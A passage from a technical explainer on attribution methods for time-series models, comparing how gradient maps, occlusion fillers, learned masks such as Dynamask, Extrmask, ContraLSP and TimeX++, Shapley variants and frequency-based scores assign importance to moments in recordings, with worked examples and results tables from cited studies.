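They also checked whether the models behave as the gradients suggest. They trained several networks to classify small photographs as sequences of 1,024 pixels, then added noise to the first or the last 32:

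| Model | Accuracy without noise | Noise on first 32 | Noise on last 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 67.4% | 65.8% | 12.6% |
| RWKV | 47.4% | 46.6% | 15.0% |
| H3 | 65.4% | 65.4% | 56.9% |
| Transformer | 58.0% | 44.7% | 53.5% |

With ten classes, Mamba's 12.6% is barely better than guessing. A gradient map that fades towards the start therefore accurately shows Mamba's sensitivity. But if the network processes the photographs row by row, the last 32 pixels are the bottom row, which rarely shows the subject. As with the simplified network, the model is most sensitive where there is little evidence.

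Contribution methods also exist for these models. *MambaLRP* (2024), for example, adapts LRP to them. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) explains that the recurrence causes no difficulty because it is linear when $A_t$ and the other operators are treated as fixed. The gates and the activation function do require new rules, as in the LSTM. With these rules, the relevance of all steps adds up to the class score, but this doesn't guarantee that each step gets the right share.

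A transformer has no forget gate, and in the table, noise at the start degraded its performance more than noise at the end. Its maps can still favour certain positions. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) studied text transformers and found that such biases vary with the attribution method, the model and even the training seed. Newer models were not necessarily less biased.

*Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (Yadav and Subbian, 2025) describes something that looks like fading in a transformer for intensive care. The model receives 231 channels every five minutes for a week and continually predicts whether the patient's circulation will fail within 12 hours. For two patients, gradient maps and SHAP maps, which approximate Shapley values, gave the highest scores to the current step and were almost empty before it. Maps for predictions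 five minutes apart also differed considerably.

This is weaker evidence than the brain-scan experiment. Current lactate and blood pressure largely define circulatory failure, so a good model may need little else, and the researchers did not test this by removing the highlighted readings. They also took the maps from moments when the patients' circulation had already failed, although the task is to predict failure in patients whose circulation has not yet failed. Some occlusion maps had scores for readings taken after the prediction. The model cannot use these readings, so the error must come from the way the maps were made.

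The same study has an example of the other fault. RETAIN, a network that uses attention to produce its own importance scores, rated nearly all channels as important once failure had begun. Temporal integrated gradients, a version of integrated gradients for time series, by contrast concentrated on one or two channels and gave them almost constant scores over the whole week.

Some newer forecasting models compute attention between channels instead of time steps. iTransformer, for example, treats each channel's whole history as one token, so its attention weights do not refer to particular moments.

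The evidence is more indirect for time-series foundation models, which learn from large collections of series and then forecast new ones. *TimeSAE* (2026) reports better explanation scores than an earlier method on two of these models, Chronos 2 and Toto, but the scores don't measure whether the explanations identify the right moments. *Time series saliency maps* (2025) splits the input of a third model, TimesFM, into a long-term trend and a seasonal cycle before applying integrated gradients. It finds that TimesFM gives too little weight to the trend, which worsens its long-range forecasts. This is useful to developers, but a trend runs through the whole series, so the finding doesn't show which moments matter.

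## What to put in place of a removed moment

Occlusion, Shapley values and integrated gradients all compare a recording with a version of it with some values removed. The classifier still needs a number in every cell, so each removed value is replaced with another number, called the *filler* here. The choice of filler can determine which moment looks important.

Text offers somewhat better options. A researcher can delete a word or replace it with a mask token, a placeholder used throughout the training of some language models. The result may still read oddly, and deleting "not" from "not funny" leaves a normal phrase with the opposite meaning. Deleting a time step causes a further problem, because every later reading moves one step earlier. If an analyst cuts step 12 from only one brain region, that region's readings run one step ahead of the others for the rest of the scan. Cutting the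 step from every region keeps them aligned but puts steps 11 and 13 side by side, which can turn a gradual rise into a jump. Most methods therefore leave the step in place and overwrite its values.

### Seven fillers for one spike

Suppose a monitor records a patient's heart rate once a minute, in beats per minute, as 60, 60, 60, 120, 60, 60, 60. The average over all patients is 70. A simple model measures how unsettled the recording is by subtracting the lowest reading from the highest, which gives 60. The table gives the occlusion score of the spike at minute 4 with seven fillers.

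| Filler | New reading at minute 4 | New output | Score of the spike | What the score compares the spike with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 60 | 0 | A stopped heart |
| Mean of this recording | 68.6 | 8.6 | 51.4 | The patient's own average, spike included |
| Mean of all patients | 70 | 10 | 50 | A typical patient |
| Noise (draws of 50, 70 and 90) | varies | 10, 10, 30 | 43.3 on average | Random plausible readings |
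| Average of minutes 3 to 5 | 80 | 20 | 40 | A flatter version of the same spike |
| Gaussian blur, one minute wide | 83.9 | 23.9 | 36.1 | A flatter version of the same spike |
| Sample from a generator | about 60 | about 0 | about 60 | What the other readings lead one to expect |

Replacing a heart rate with zero creates a new event. The drop to 0 is as large as the rise to 120, so the model's output doesn't change and the spike is assigned no importance. Zero is safer after researchers have rescaled each channel to an average of 0, because it then represents the channel's average over the whole dataset, as Enguehard points out in *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions* (2023).

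A dataset average leans towards the larger class. If 90 surviving patients have an average blood pressure of 80 and 10 dying patients have an average of 60, the overall average is 78, and replacing a normal reading with 78 changes almost nothing. *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* averages each class and then averages the results, which gives 70 here, and reports that this filler works better than zeros. An average can also be unlike any real recording. For example, brain waves that peak at different moments in different people cancel out to a nearly flat line.

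The two local fillers have a different weakness. They contain part of the value they are supposed to remove, and the problem gets worse when an event lasts longer. If the heart rate is 120 from minute 3 to minute 5, replacing all three minutes with their three-minute averages gives 100, 120 and 100. The highest reading is still 120, so the whole episode scores zero. Blur suits a model that reacts to sharp peaks, but it hides a model's reliance on a steady abnormal level.

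A generator, which FIT and WinIT use, is the most realistic option in the table, but its filler depends on the pattern it has learned. Enguehard gives the example of a series with regular spikes and one larger spike at the end. Blurring a regular spike changes the series a lot, so that spike may look important. Replacing it with another spike changes nothing, so the spike scores zero. Enguehard considers that score correct, but whether it is depends on the model. A model that estimates heart rate by counting beats relies on the regular spikes, and a low score means only that they could be predicted from the rest of the series.

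### Dynamask: keeping as little as possible

Overwriting one cell at a time also ignores combinations. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, instead search for a small set of cells that is enough to preserve the prediction. Their method, Dynamask, gives each cell a mask value $m_{t,i}$ between 0 and 1, which becomes its score. A cell with a value of 1 stays as it was, and a cell with a value of 0 becomes pure filler:

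$$\tilde{x}_{t,i} = m_{t,i}\, x_{t,i} + (1 - m_{t,i})\, \mu_{t,i}, \qquad \mu_{t,i} = \frac{1}{2W+1} \sum_{s=t-W}^{t+W} x_{s,i}$$

Here $\mu_{t,i}$ is the average of the channel over a window around step $t$. A second version averages only over the current and earlier steps, and a third blurs the channel more strongly where the mask value is lower.

Dynamask finds the mask $M$ by gradient descent on

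$$\mathcal{L}\big(f(X), f(\tilde{X})\big) + \lambda_a \big\lVert \mathrm{sort}(M) - r_a \big\rVert^2 + \lambda_c \sum_{t,i} \big| m_{t+1,i} - m_{t,i} \big|$$

The first term measures how far the prediction moves. The second sorts the mask values and compares them with a list $r_a$ in which a fraction $a$ of the entries are 1 and the rest 0. With ten cells and $a = 0.1$, a mask with one cell at 1 and the rest at 0 has a penalty of 0, while a mask with two cells at 0.5 and the rest at 0 has a penalty of 0.5. The term therefore limits how many cells the mask keeps and pushes each value towards 0 or 1. The third term penalises jumps in the scores from one step to the next.

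The resulting mask shows which cells are *sufficient*, given the filler. In the earlier example of a model that outputs $\max(x_{10}, x_{40})$, either step is enough, so the smallest mask keeps one and drops the other, and the objective doesn't determine which. An analyst who reads the mask as a full account of when the evidence occurred would miss the dropped step.

Each mask fits only one recording, so every new recording needs its own optimisation, which takes many passes through the classifier. A user who wants the smallest sufficient set has to repeat this for several values of $a$. Computing the filler usually takes less computation, although blur compares every step with every other. For a series of 10,000 steps, blur needs 100 million weights per channel, while a moving average needs a few values per step.

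Crabbé and van der Schaar tested Dynamask on a version of the State data described earlier. This version counted the deciding channel as important at every step, not only when the state changes, so exactly a third of the cells matter. Dynamask marked 32% of cells as important and integrated gradients marked 87%. On Yadav and Subbian's intensive care data, mask-based methods produced maps that changed less from step to step than the gradient maps and had higher scores close to the onset of organ failure. This is weak evidence for Dynamask, because its objective rewards smooth maps whether or not the classifier's behaviour is smooth.

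### Extrmask: learning the filler as well

Enguehard's own method, Extrmask, replaces the local average with a small recurrent network, $\mathrm{NN}$, that learns the filler together with the mask:

$$\tilde{X} = M \odot X + (1 - M) \odot \mathrm{NN}(X)$$

$$\min_{M,\,\mathrm{NN}} \; \lambda_1 \lVert M \rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \lVert \mathrm{NN}(X) \rVert_1 + \mathcal{L}\big(f(X), f(\tilde{X})\big)$$

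The first term adds up the mask values, so it favours keeping few cells, and the last term again preserves the prediction. Without the middle term, the network could copy the recording and set every mask value to 0. This would preserve the prediction perfectly, but no cell would seem to matter. When Enguehard made the middle term ten times weaker, recall of the important cells in a simulated test fell from 0.75 to 0.08.

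The middle term also undermines the motivation for the method. Suppose the classifier needs a regular spike that is 3 units high. If the network rebuilds the spike, the middle term adds 3 to the objective, while keeping the real cell adds only 1, because both weights were 1 in the experiments. Marking the spike as important therefore gives a lower objective than rebuilding it. If the classifier doesn't need the spike, a filler of zero gives the lowest objective. The learned spike that Enguehard's example requires doesn't minimise the objective in either case.

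Enguehard's results suggest that the filler network adds fairly little. The classifier predicted deaths in hospital from the MIMIC-III records described earlier. After Enguehard replaced the top fifth of cells with zeros, the classifier's accuracy was 97.5% with Dynamask's ranking and 94.3% with Extrmask's. It was 95.1% with a version of Extrmask that learned the mask but always used zero as the filler, so most of the improvement came without a learned filler. Enguehard attributes this to many vital signs barely changing during a patient's stay. Dynamask replaces a steadily abnormal reading with one almost as abnormal, while a zero filler replaces it with the average of all patients.

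Extrmask drops the search over $a$, so it avoids training several masks per patient. Its scores have no sign. On average it gave later hours higher scores, and a separate check confirmed that this recurrent classifier relied more on those hours. Masking the last 12 hourly readings turned every positive prediction negative, while masking early readings had little effect.

### ContraLSP: fillers from a different group

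A filler that stays close to the original may preserve the very evidence it should remove. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations*, therefore train the filler to resemble recordings of a different kind. Their method, ContraLSP, sorts the fillers for a batch of recordings into two clusters. It then trains the network that produces each filler $x^r$ to minimise

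$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cntr}} = \max\big(0,\; D_{\text{other}} - D_{\text{own}} - 1\big) + \lVert x^r \rVert_1$$

where $D_{\text{own}}$ is the average distance to similar fillers in the same cluster and $D_{\text{other}}$ the average distance to fillers in the other cluster. The first term is above zero unless the filler is nearly as close to the other cluster as to its own, or closer. The clustering uses no class labels, so the other cluster need not be the other class, and the researchers acknowledge that the contrast may be too weak for this reason.

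The mask value comes from a gate with random noise $\epsilon$ during training:

$$m = \min\big(1, \max(0, \mu' + \epsilon)\big), \qquad \mu' = \frac{\mu}{1 + e^{-\tau(X)\,\mu}}$$

Each cell of each recording has its own $\mu$, and a small network $\tau$ uses the channel's trend to adjust how sharply the gate opens. A penalty counts the gates likely to be open instead of adding up mask values. The full objective is the change in the prediction plus $\alpha$ times this count plus $\beta$ times $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cntr}}$. Training took 200 to 500 passes through the data. For the fMRI recordings described earlier, ContraLSP would have to learn 15,480 values of $\mu$ per volunteer, and a new set for each new volunteer.

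The contrastive filler gives the method its name but seems to contribute little. On a simulated test in which the important channel switches over time, removing the contrastive loss lowered precision from 0.98 to 0.97 and recall from 0.80 to 0.79. Removing $\tau$ lowered precision to 0.92. The researchers also measured how far different fillers shifted the distribution of the data:

| Filler | Few important steps | Few important channels |
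|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.073 | 0.059 |
| Zero | 0.052 | 0.042 |
| ContraLSP | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| Extrmask | 0.022 | 0.010 |

A lower score means the filler is closer to the data, so Extrmask's filler was more realistic than ContraLSP's. But realism alone is a poor goal, because a perfect copy of the recording is completely realistic and removes nothing. A filler has to be both realistic and uninformative, and these aims conflict when the rest of the recording already reveals the answer.

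Comparisons between these methods are also less stable than their small error bars suggest. Three studies ran versions of the State test, with these areas under the precision and recall curves:

| Study | Dynamask | Extrmask | ContraLSP | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crabbé and van der Schaar | 0.88, 0.70 | | | 0.56, 0.78 |
| Enguehard | 0.71, 0.76 | 0.89, 0.78 | | 0.92, 0.45 |
| Liu and colleagues | 0.36, 0.79 | 0.87, 0.77 | 0.90, 0.81 | 0.93, 0.34 |

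Dynamask's precision drops from 0.88 to 0.36, and integrated gradients goes from far below Dynamask to far above it. Enguehard attributes some of the differences to faults in the original Dynamask code.

### TimeX and TimeX++: copies and generators

One can also train a classifier to cope with unrealistic fillers. *TimeX++* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method, TimeX, which trains a copy of the classifier on masked recordings until the copy's outputs match those of the original on complete recordings. This requires access to the classifier's internal structure, and the copy may reach the same outputs in a different way.

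They also describe a *signalling* problem. Suppose the network that chooses the mask keeps step 1 of every card-guessing scan and step 2 of every object-task scan. A copy trained on such recordings can learn to predict the label from the position of the surviving step, so the mask looks like an excellent explanation even if neither step contains any evidence.

TimeX++ keeps the original classifier and trains two new networks. The first reads a recording and gives each cell a probability $\pi_{t,i}$ of being kept, from which the method forms a mask $M$ of zeros and ones. Random noise $b$, with the average and variance of each cell over the dataset, fills the gaps:

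$$X^{\text{pad}} = M \odot X + (1 - M) \odot b$$

The second network turns this patchwork into a more realistic series $\tilde{X}$, which goes to the classifier. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}\big(f(X), f(\tilde{X})\big) + \beta\,\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{data}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{pad}}\big) + \alpha \sum_{t,i} \left[ \pi_{t,i} \ln \frac{\pi_{t,i}}{r} + (1 - \pi_{t,i}) \ln \frac{1 - \pi_{t,i}}{1 - r} \right] + \mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}$$

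where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{data}}$ keeps $\tilde{X}$ similar to real recordings, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pad}}$ keeps it close to the patchwork and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}$ discourages fragmented masks. The sum stands in for a quantity that is hard to estimate. The underlying idea, the *information bottleneck*, is to keep as little information about the recording as possible and as much about its label as possible.

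The new generator could bring the signalling problem back. Training rewards it for producing a series that gets the original label, so it might use the code in the mask to add the missing evidence to $\tilde{X}$. Requiring $\tilde{X}$ to stay close to the patchwork limits this but doesn't rule it out.

*Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a successor, uses $r = 0.5$ by default for relevance maps. At that setting, a cell's penalty is 0 if it has an even chance of being kept and 0.69 if it is certain to be kept or certain to be dropped, so the penalty does not favour small masks. For the paper's second task, the default is $r = 0.1$, and the penalty is 2.30 for a cell that is certain to be kept and 0.11 for one that is certain to be dropped.

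That second task is to generate *counterfactuals*, altered recordings that the classifier would label differently. The 2026 version alters only the masked cells, on the grounds that an unrestricted search tends to find meaningless noise that changes the label. Zheng and colleagues argue that this also verifies the mask, because changing the masked cells changes the label. But changing cells that are sufficient for a prediction may not reverse it. For the model $\max(x_{10}, x_{40})$, step 10 alone is a sufficient mask, but no change to step 10 can lower the output while step 40 holds a 1.

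Both versions of TimeX++ train their networks once on the whole dataset, then compute the mask for each new recording in one pass through the first network. This is a practical advantage over methods that fit a mask to each recording.

### TIMING: leaving part of the recording in place

In integrated gradients, the baseline serves as the filler. A baseline of zero fades every cell at once. In the heart-rate example, the spike stays the highest reading all along the path, and the method gives it 120 points and the quiet minutes −60 in total. With a baseline of 70 in every cell, the spike gets 50 and the quiet minutes 10. Both results are complete, even though they give the spike very different scores. If only minute 4 fades from 120 to 0 while the others stay as recorded, the spike gets 0, the same as with occlusion by zero.

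Jang and colleagues criticise the usual zero baseline for two reasons. Because every reading shrinks by the same factor, the path never shows what happens when the relation between two moments breaks. The half-faded recordings may also be unlike anything the classifier saw in training. Their method, TIMING, fades some stretches of each channel and leaves others at their real values:

$$R_{t,i} = \mathbb{E}_M \left[ x_{t,i} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(\alpha\, M \odot X + (1 - M) \odot X\big)}{\partial x_{t,i}}\, d\alpha \;\middle|\; M_{t,i} = 1 \right]$$

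In this formula, a mask value of 1 marks a cell that fades, the opposite of Dynamask's convention. The formula averages over random masks, each made of segments (50 by default) that are 10 to 48 steps long. TIMING draws one new mask for every point on the path instead of computing a full path for every mask, so it takes about as long as integrated gradients. It took 0.04 seconds per patient on MIMIC-III. Jang and colleagues excluded methods that need training from the speed comparison because those methods take much longer.

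The scores keep their signs but no longer have to add up to the change in output. TIMING can also create odd recordings of its own, because a half-faded segment may border an untouched one.

To test TIMING, Jang and colleagues removed the 50 highest-ranked cells one at a time, replaced them with zeros and added up the changes in the prediction. Integrated gradients scored 0.342, a version that used individually chosen random cells scored up to 0.354, and TIMING scored 0.366. When they used average values instead of zeros, the scores were 0.172, 0.175 and 0.177 respectively, with standard errors of 0.011. The benefit of using segments was therefore small on these records, though TIMING scored about double what integrated gradients did on one industrial dataset.

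The ranking of the mask-based methods also changed in the same experiments. ContraLSP had the strongest effect on accuracy of all 14 methods when the researchers removed a fifth of the cells at once, but it scored lowest, at 0.013, in the test with 50 removals one at a time. TimeX++ scored 0.027 in that test. According to Jang and colleagues, mask-based methods tend to give zero importance to evidence against the prediction. This gives them an advantage when many cells are removed at once, because the effects of removing evidence for and against the prediction would otherwise cancel out.

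Enguehard's software library contains a simpler variant, temporal integrated gradients. It scores step $t$ by cutting off everything after $t$, keeping everything before it and fading only the readings at $t$. The path stays close to real data, but each score refers to a recording that ends at $t$, so the method suits a model that monitors data as it arrives better than a classifier trained on complete scans.

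### Three small models and one correlated series

Realistic fillers create their own difficulty when neighbouring readings are correlated. *Interventional* removal replaces a value with draws from the whole dataset, regardless of what the other cells contain, while *conditional* removal draws only values that fit the other cells. In the heart-rate table, the noise filler is interventional and the generator is conditional.

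The difference matters because an early reading can be related to the output in two ways. Its effect is *direct* if the model uses that reading, and *mediated* if the reading influences or predicts a later one and the model uses only the later one.

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations*, from July 2026, examines this with forecasting models that read two values, $x_1$ and then $x_2$. Two of them appeared earlier:

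$$f_1 = \beta x_2, \qquad f_2 = \beta x_2 + \gamma x_1$$

The data follow $x_2 = \delta x_1 + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random noise. A simple score for $x_1$ is the average amount by which knowing $x_1$ changes the expected output. For $f_1$ this score is proportional to $|\beta\delta|$, although $f_1$ never uses $x_1$. For $f_2$ it is proportional to $|\beta\delta + \gamma|$. If $\beta = 1$, $\delta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = -1$, both expressions equal 0.5, so a model that ignores $x_1$ gets the same score as one that subtracts it.

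The third model concerns data without noise, where $x_2$ is always exactly $\delta x_1$:

$$f_3 = \beta x_2 + \gamma\,(x_2 - \delta x_1)$$

The bracket is zero for every series that can occur, so $f_3$ and $f_1$ always agree on real data. With $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = \delta = 0.5$, $f_3$ simplifies to $1.5x_2 - 0.25x_1$. For the series (2, 1), both models output 1. Setting $x_1$ to zero gives (0, 1), which cannot occur because $x_2$ must be half of $x_1$. For this altered series, $f_1$ still outputs 1, but $f_3$ outputs 1.5.

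The paper adds a second condition to its rule, mentioned earlier, that an input should score zero if the others make it redundant. Models that agree on all realistic data must also get the same scores. By its reckoning, $x_1$ should score zero under $f_1$ and $f_3$ and above zero under $f_2$. It tested existing methods, including three (TimeSHAP, ShapTime and TS-MULE) that adapt general techniques to sequences. These are the average sizes of the score for $x_1$:

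| Method | $f_1$ | $f_2$ | $f_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Answer the paper requires* | *0* | *above 0* | *0* |
| KernelSHAP (approximate Shapley values) | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| TS-MULE | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients, temporal integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| FIT, WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
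| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Every gradient and Shapley-based method gives $x_1$ a nonzero score under $f_3$. The paper describes FIT, WinIT and Dynamask as the most promising because they do not. But FIT and WinIT also miss the direct effect in $f_2$, and a method that returned zero for every cell would do equally well in this table. Dynamask's success on $f_2$ and TS-MULE's failure on $f_1$ each depend on a score of 0.01.

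Only conditional Shapley values wrongly credit $x_1$ in a model like $f_1$, although the paper also states that interventional ones do. With conditional removal, learning $x_1$ first reveals something about $x_2$, so $x_1$ gets half of $\beta\delta(x_1 - \bar{x}_1)$, where $\bar{x}_1$ is its average. With interventional removal, changing $x_1$ never changes $f_1$, so its score is exactly zero. This is consistent with the paper's own KernelSHAP result of 0.00.

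### True to the model or true to the data

In 2020, Janzing and colleagues defended interventional removal, arguing that a model's inputs cause its output, so one should set them directly, as in an experiment. The same year, Chen and colleagues argued in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right choice between the two kinds of removal depends on the application.

For the series (2, 1), with both averages at zero, the scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are:

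| Score | $f_1$ | $f_3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional Shapley values | (0, 1) | (−0.5, 1.5) |
| Conditional Shapley values | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |
| Conditional removal of one value at a time | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

If the aim is to be true to the model, the scores for $f_1$ and $f_3$ should differ, because the functions differ. Suppose the sensor for the first value fails and reports 0. The output of $f_1$ is still correct, but the output of $f_3$ is 50% too high. An engineer needs to know this before the sensor fails, and a score based only on realistic data would not show it. On this view, the 0.20 that integrated gradients gives under $f_3$ is correct.

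If the aim is to be true to the data, the scores should be the same. A neuroscientist who wants to know what in the recordings distinguished two tasks cares little about how a network would respond to impossible brain activity. Ordinary training also does little to control that response, so two networks trained from different random starting points could, like $f_1$ and $f_3$, be equally accurate on every scan but give different interventional maps.

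Being true to the data still doesn't settle which scores are right. The methods in the last two rows of the table both treat $f_1$ and $f_3$ alike, but one divides the credit between the two moments and the other gives none to either. Conditional Shapley values include mediated effects, so they can credit a moment the model never used. Conditional removal of single values gives a moment no credit for information that neighbouring moments also contain. In fMRI, blood oxygen changes slowly, so the scans just before and after a moment contain most of the same information, and nearly every single step can look unimportant.

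## Evidence that no single time step carries

A single step of an fMRI recording can look unimportant because its neighbours contain the same information. Trends, rhythms and the shape of a heartbeat pose a different problem, because this evidence lies only in how the values at many steps relate to one another.

A trend is the simplest case. Take a model that estimates the slope of one channel over five steps by the usual least-squares formula:

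$$S = -0.2\,x_1 - 0.1\,x_2 + 0\,x_3 + 0.1\,x_4 + 0.2\,x_5$$

Two recordings that both rise by exactly 1 per step get these contributions, with a baseline of zero:

| Recording | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1 |
| −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |

In the first recording, the last step seems to account for the whole trend, and the first two steps seem to count against it. In the second, which is the same recording minus its average, the evidence seems to lie at both ends. All ten scores are correct, but because the channel rose throughout, neither row shows when the rise happened.

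### Telling 10 Hz from 11 Hz

With rhythms, there is also a mathematical limit. If two waves of 10 and 11 Hz (cycles per second) start together, the faster one is only a tenth of a cycle ahead after 0.1 seconds, and a little noise can hide the difference. After a full second it is a whole cycle ahead. In general, telling apart two frequencies that differ by $\Delta f$ takes a stretch of signal that lasts about

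$$T \approx \frac{1}{\Delta f}$$

A single sample cannot determine the frequency of a wave. Three neighbouring samples are usually enough if the wave is perfectly pure and free of noise, but brain recordings are neither. No single millisecond therefore makes a recording 10 Hz rather than 11 Hz.

An attribution method scores each time step separately, even when the evidence is a rhythm that no single step carries. A simple detector might multiply the recording by a 10 Hz cosine wave and add up the products. If the recording is itself that wave, the contribution at time $t$ is $\cos^2(2\pi \cdot 10t)$, which peaks 20 times a second and drops to zero between peaks. The scores rise and fall although the rhythm is steady, and a reader could easily mistake the peaks for a series of brief events.

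Evidence in text can also extend over several tokens. In "not funny", neither word has the meaning of the phrase, and removing either one loses that meaning. But the phrase has a beginning and an end, so a reader can mark both words. A rhythm that lasts a minute has no such location, because every second of it is equally good evidence. A closer parallel in text would be a classifier that recognises an author by their short sentences, since no particular word makes a sentence short.

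In *Post-hoc Saliency Methods Fail to Capture Latent Feature Importance in Time Series Data*, Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi (2023) concluded that maps over time steps miss latent features, which are properties such as a frequency or a trend that the raw values contain only jointly. In *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers*, Frehr, Pelayo and colleagues (2026) point out a related weakness of masks such as Dynamask and Extrmask. These masks keep or remove everything at a time step, so they can't show that a model uses one rhythm and ignores another that occurs at the same time.

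### Scoring frequencies instead of moments

One solution is to score something other than single time steps. *timeXplain* (Mujkanovic, Doskoč and colleagues, 2020) lets users choose between stretches of time, frequencies and summary statistics of the series. *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2023) shows how to get frequency scores from a model that reads raw time steps, without retraining it.

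Their method relies on the Fourier transform, which writes a recording as a sum of waves. If $s_{k,n}$ is the value of wave $k$ at step $n$, then $x_n = \sum_k s_{k,n}$. Vielhaben and colleagues treat this sum as an extra layer in front of the network. The network's output stays the same, but LRP can now go back one layer further and divide each step's relevance among the waves in proportion to what each supplied:

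$$R_k = \sum_n \frac{s_{k,n}}{x_n}\, R_n$$

Suppose a step has the value 2, made up of 3 from a slow wave and −1 from a fast one, and its relevance is 4. Dividing that relevance between the waves in proportion to their contributions gives the slow wave 6 and the fast wave −2. The total over all waves equals the total over all steps, just as the total stays the same when a word's embedding is recoded. But every wave runs through the whole recording, so the new scores contain no information about time.

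For some questions, scoring frequencies is more informative than scoring time steps. In one example, a classifier identified a speaker's sex from recordings of spoken digits. Its importance scores over time were spread fairly evenly across the loud part of the recording and did not show how the classifier worked. The frequency scores were highest at 99–156 Hz and some higher bands for men, and at 182–255 Hz and 392–487 Hz for women. The lowest of these bands for each sex is close to the normal pitch of the voice.

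A second experiment is more convincing because the researchers put the misleading feature in the data themselves. They added noise only to recordings of the word "zero" and trained a classifier on the result. It then labelled 98% of noisy recordings as "zero", whatever the speaker had said. The time map showed this only as some relevance before and after the spoken word. The frequency map put the relevance between 0 and 50 Hz, where the noise was.

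Vielhaben and colleagues' third finding is less certain. Judging by its time map, a classifier of heartbeats in electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, seemed to rely on the sharp central spike of each beat, as a cardiologist would. In 44.3% of beats, however, frequency zero, the average of the whole recording, had the largest frequency score. They conclude that the classifier had learned to use the average instead of the features cardiologists use.

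But a spike is also a sum of waves, including the average. For example, if a model outputs the third value of the recording 0, 0, 4, 0, all the relevance in time belongs to step 3. The Fourier transform splits that 4 into 1 for the average, 2 for a slow wave and 1 for a fast one, so a quarter of the relevance goes to the average even though the model uses only one time step. A more direct test would be to shift the average of each ECG and check whether the predictions change.

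A compromise is to cut the recording into windows and apply the Fourier transform to each. This gives every score a rough time and a rough frequency, and the limit above determines how rough. Vielhaben and colleagues trained a network to detect four waves that completed 5, 16, 32 and 53 cycles in a recording. They then measured what share of the positive relevance went to the right frequencies:

| Length of each window | Share on the right frequencies |
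|---|---|
| Whole recording | 0.94 |
| Half | 0.80 |
| A quarter | 0.67 |
| A tenth | 0.36 |

In a window a tenth as long as the recording, the slowest wave completes only half a cycle. The waves lasted for the whole recording, so this test showed the drawback of short windows but not of long ones. If a real burst of 10 Hz activity lasts half a second, a ten-second window can show the rhythm but not when in those ten seconds it occurred.

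Masks can also work on frequencies. Frehr and colleagues describe two earlier methods, both by Brüsch and colleagues. FreqRISE randomly removes frequencies, either from the whole signal or at particular times, and scores each one by how the classifier responds when it is present. It needs thousands of random masks (10,000 in their experiments), and its maps are often noisy. FLEXtime splits the signal into frequency bands and learns which bands are enough to preserve the prediction. Its mask has no time axis, so it suits only signals whose frequency content stays the same throughout.

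Frehr and colleagues' own method, XACT, learns a mask $M$ over both axes. If $g$ converts the recording $X$ into times and frequencies and $g^{-1}$ converts it back, the classifier receives

$$\tilde{X} = g^{-1}\big(M \odot g(X)\big)$$

Training shrinks and smooths the mask while keeping the prediction close to the original, and it penalises mask values where the signal has almost no energy. XACT can use fixed windows or wavelets, which are short test patterns that get longer as the frequency gets lower. Wavelets therefore locate fast events precisely in time and slow ones precisely in frequency. They distribute the uncertainty between time and frequency more sensibly than fixed windows do, but they don't remove it.

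One test of XACT used artificial telephone keypad tones. Each sample contained the two tones of one key in one of ten 21-millisecond windows, along with other tones as distractors. On average, 97% of XACT's two top-ranked cells were correct, compared with 93% for FreqRISE and 84% for LRP. Windows this short separate frequencies about 47 Hz apart, which is fine enough for keypad tones but far too coarse to distinguish 10 Hz from 11 Hz.

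No method was best on every measure for real recordings of sleep and speech. With FreqRISE on the sleep data, restoring only the top-ranked parts of a recording raised the average probability of the correct class to 0.95, although the classifier was only 80% accurate on complete recordings. A classifier can therefore assign a higher probability to a class for an edited recording than for a real one, which is a reason to be careful with high scores on such tests.

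### Windows, older events and segments

If timing matters, an attribution method can keep the time axis and score segments of several time steps rather than single steps. This also makes Shapley values feasible to compute, because there are far fewer segments to combine. Each method makes its own assumption about where segments begin and end.

WindowSHAP divides the recording into windows and gives each window one Shapley value. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* (2025) describes a dynamic version that uses wide windows for uninformative stretches and narrow ones where importance is concentrated. In its example, an analyst wants to know whether a model's prediction of a government default is based on a year of gradual decline or on a shock in the last week.

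Scoring windows of time steps assumes that the evidence fits inside the windows. Suppose a model outputs 1 if a channel is high for four steps in a row and 0 otherwise, and each window covers four steps. If the channel is high during steps 5 to 8, the window that covers those steps gets the full score of 1. If the same pulse comes two steps later, during steps 7 to 10, the windows for steps 5 to 8 and 9 to 12 get ½ each. The evidence now looks half as strong and twice as long, although only its timing has changed.

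Tests of attribution often need a score for every time step, so a segment's score has to be divided among its steps. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) proposes accounting for the segment's length so that the step scores still add up to the segment's score. For example, each step in a ten-step segment with a score of 5 would get 0.5. This division adds no information about timing within the segment.

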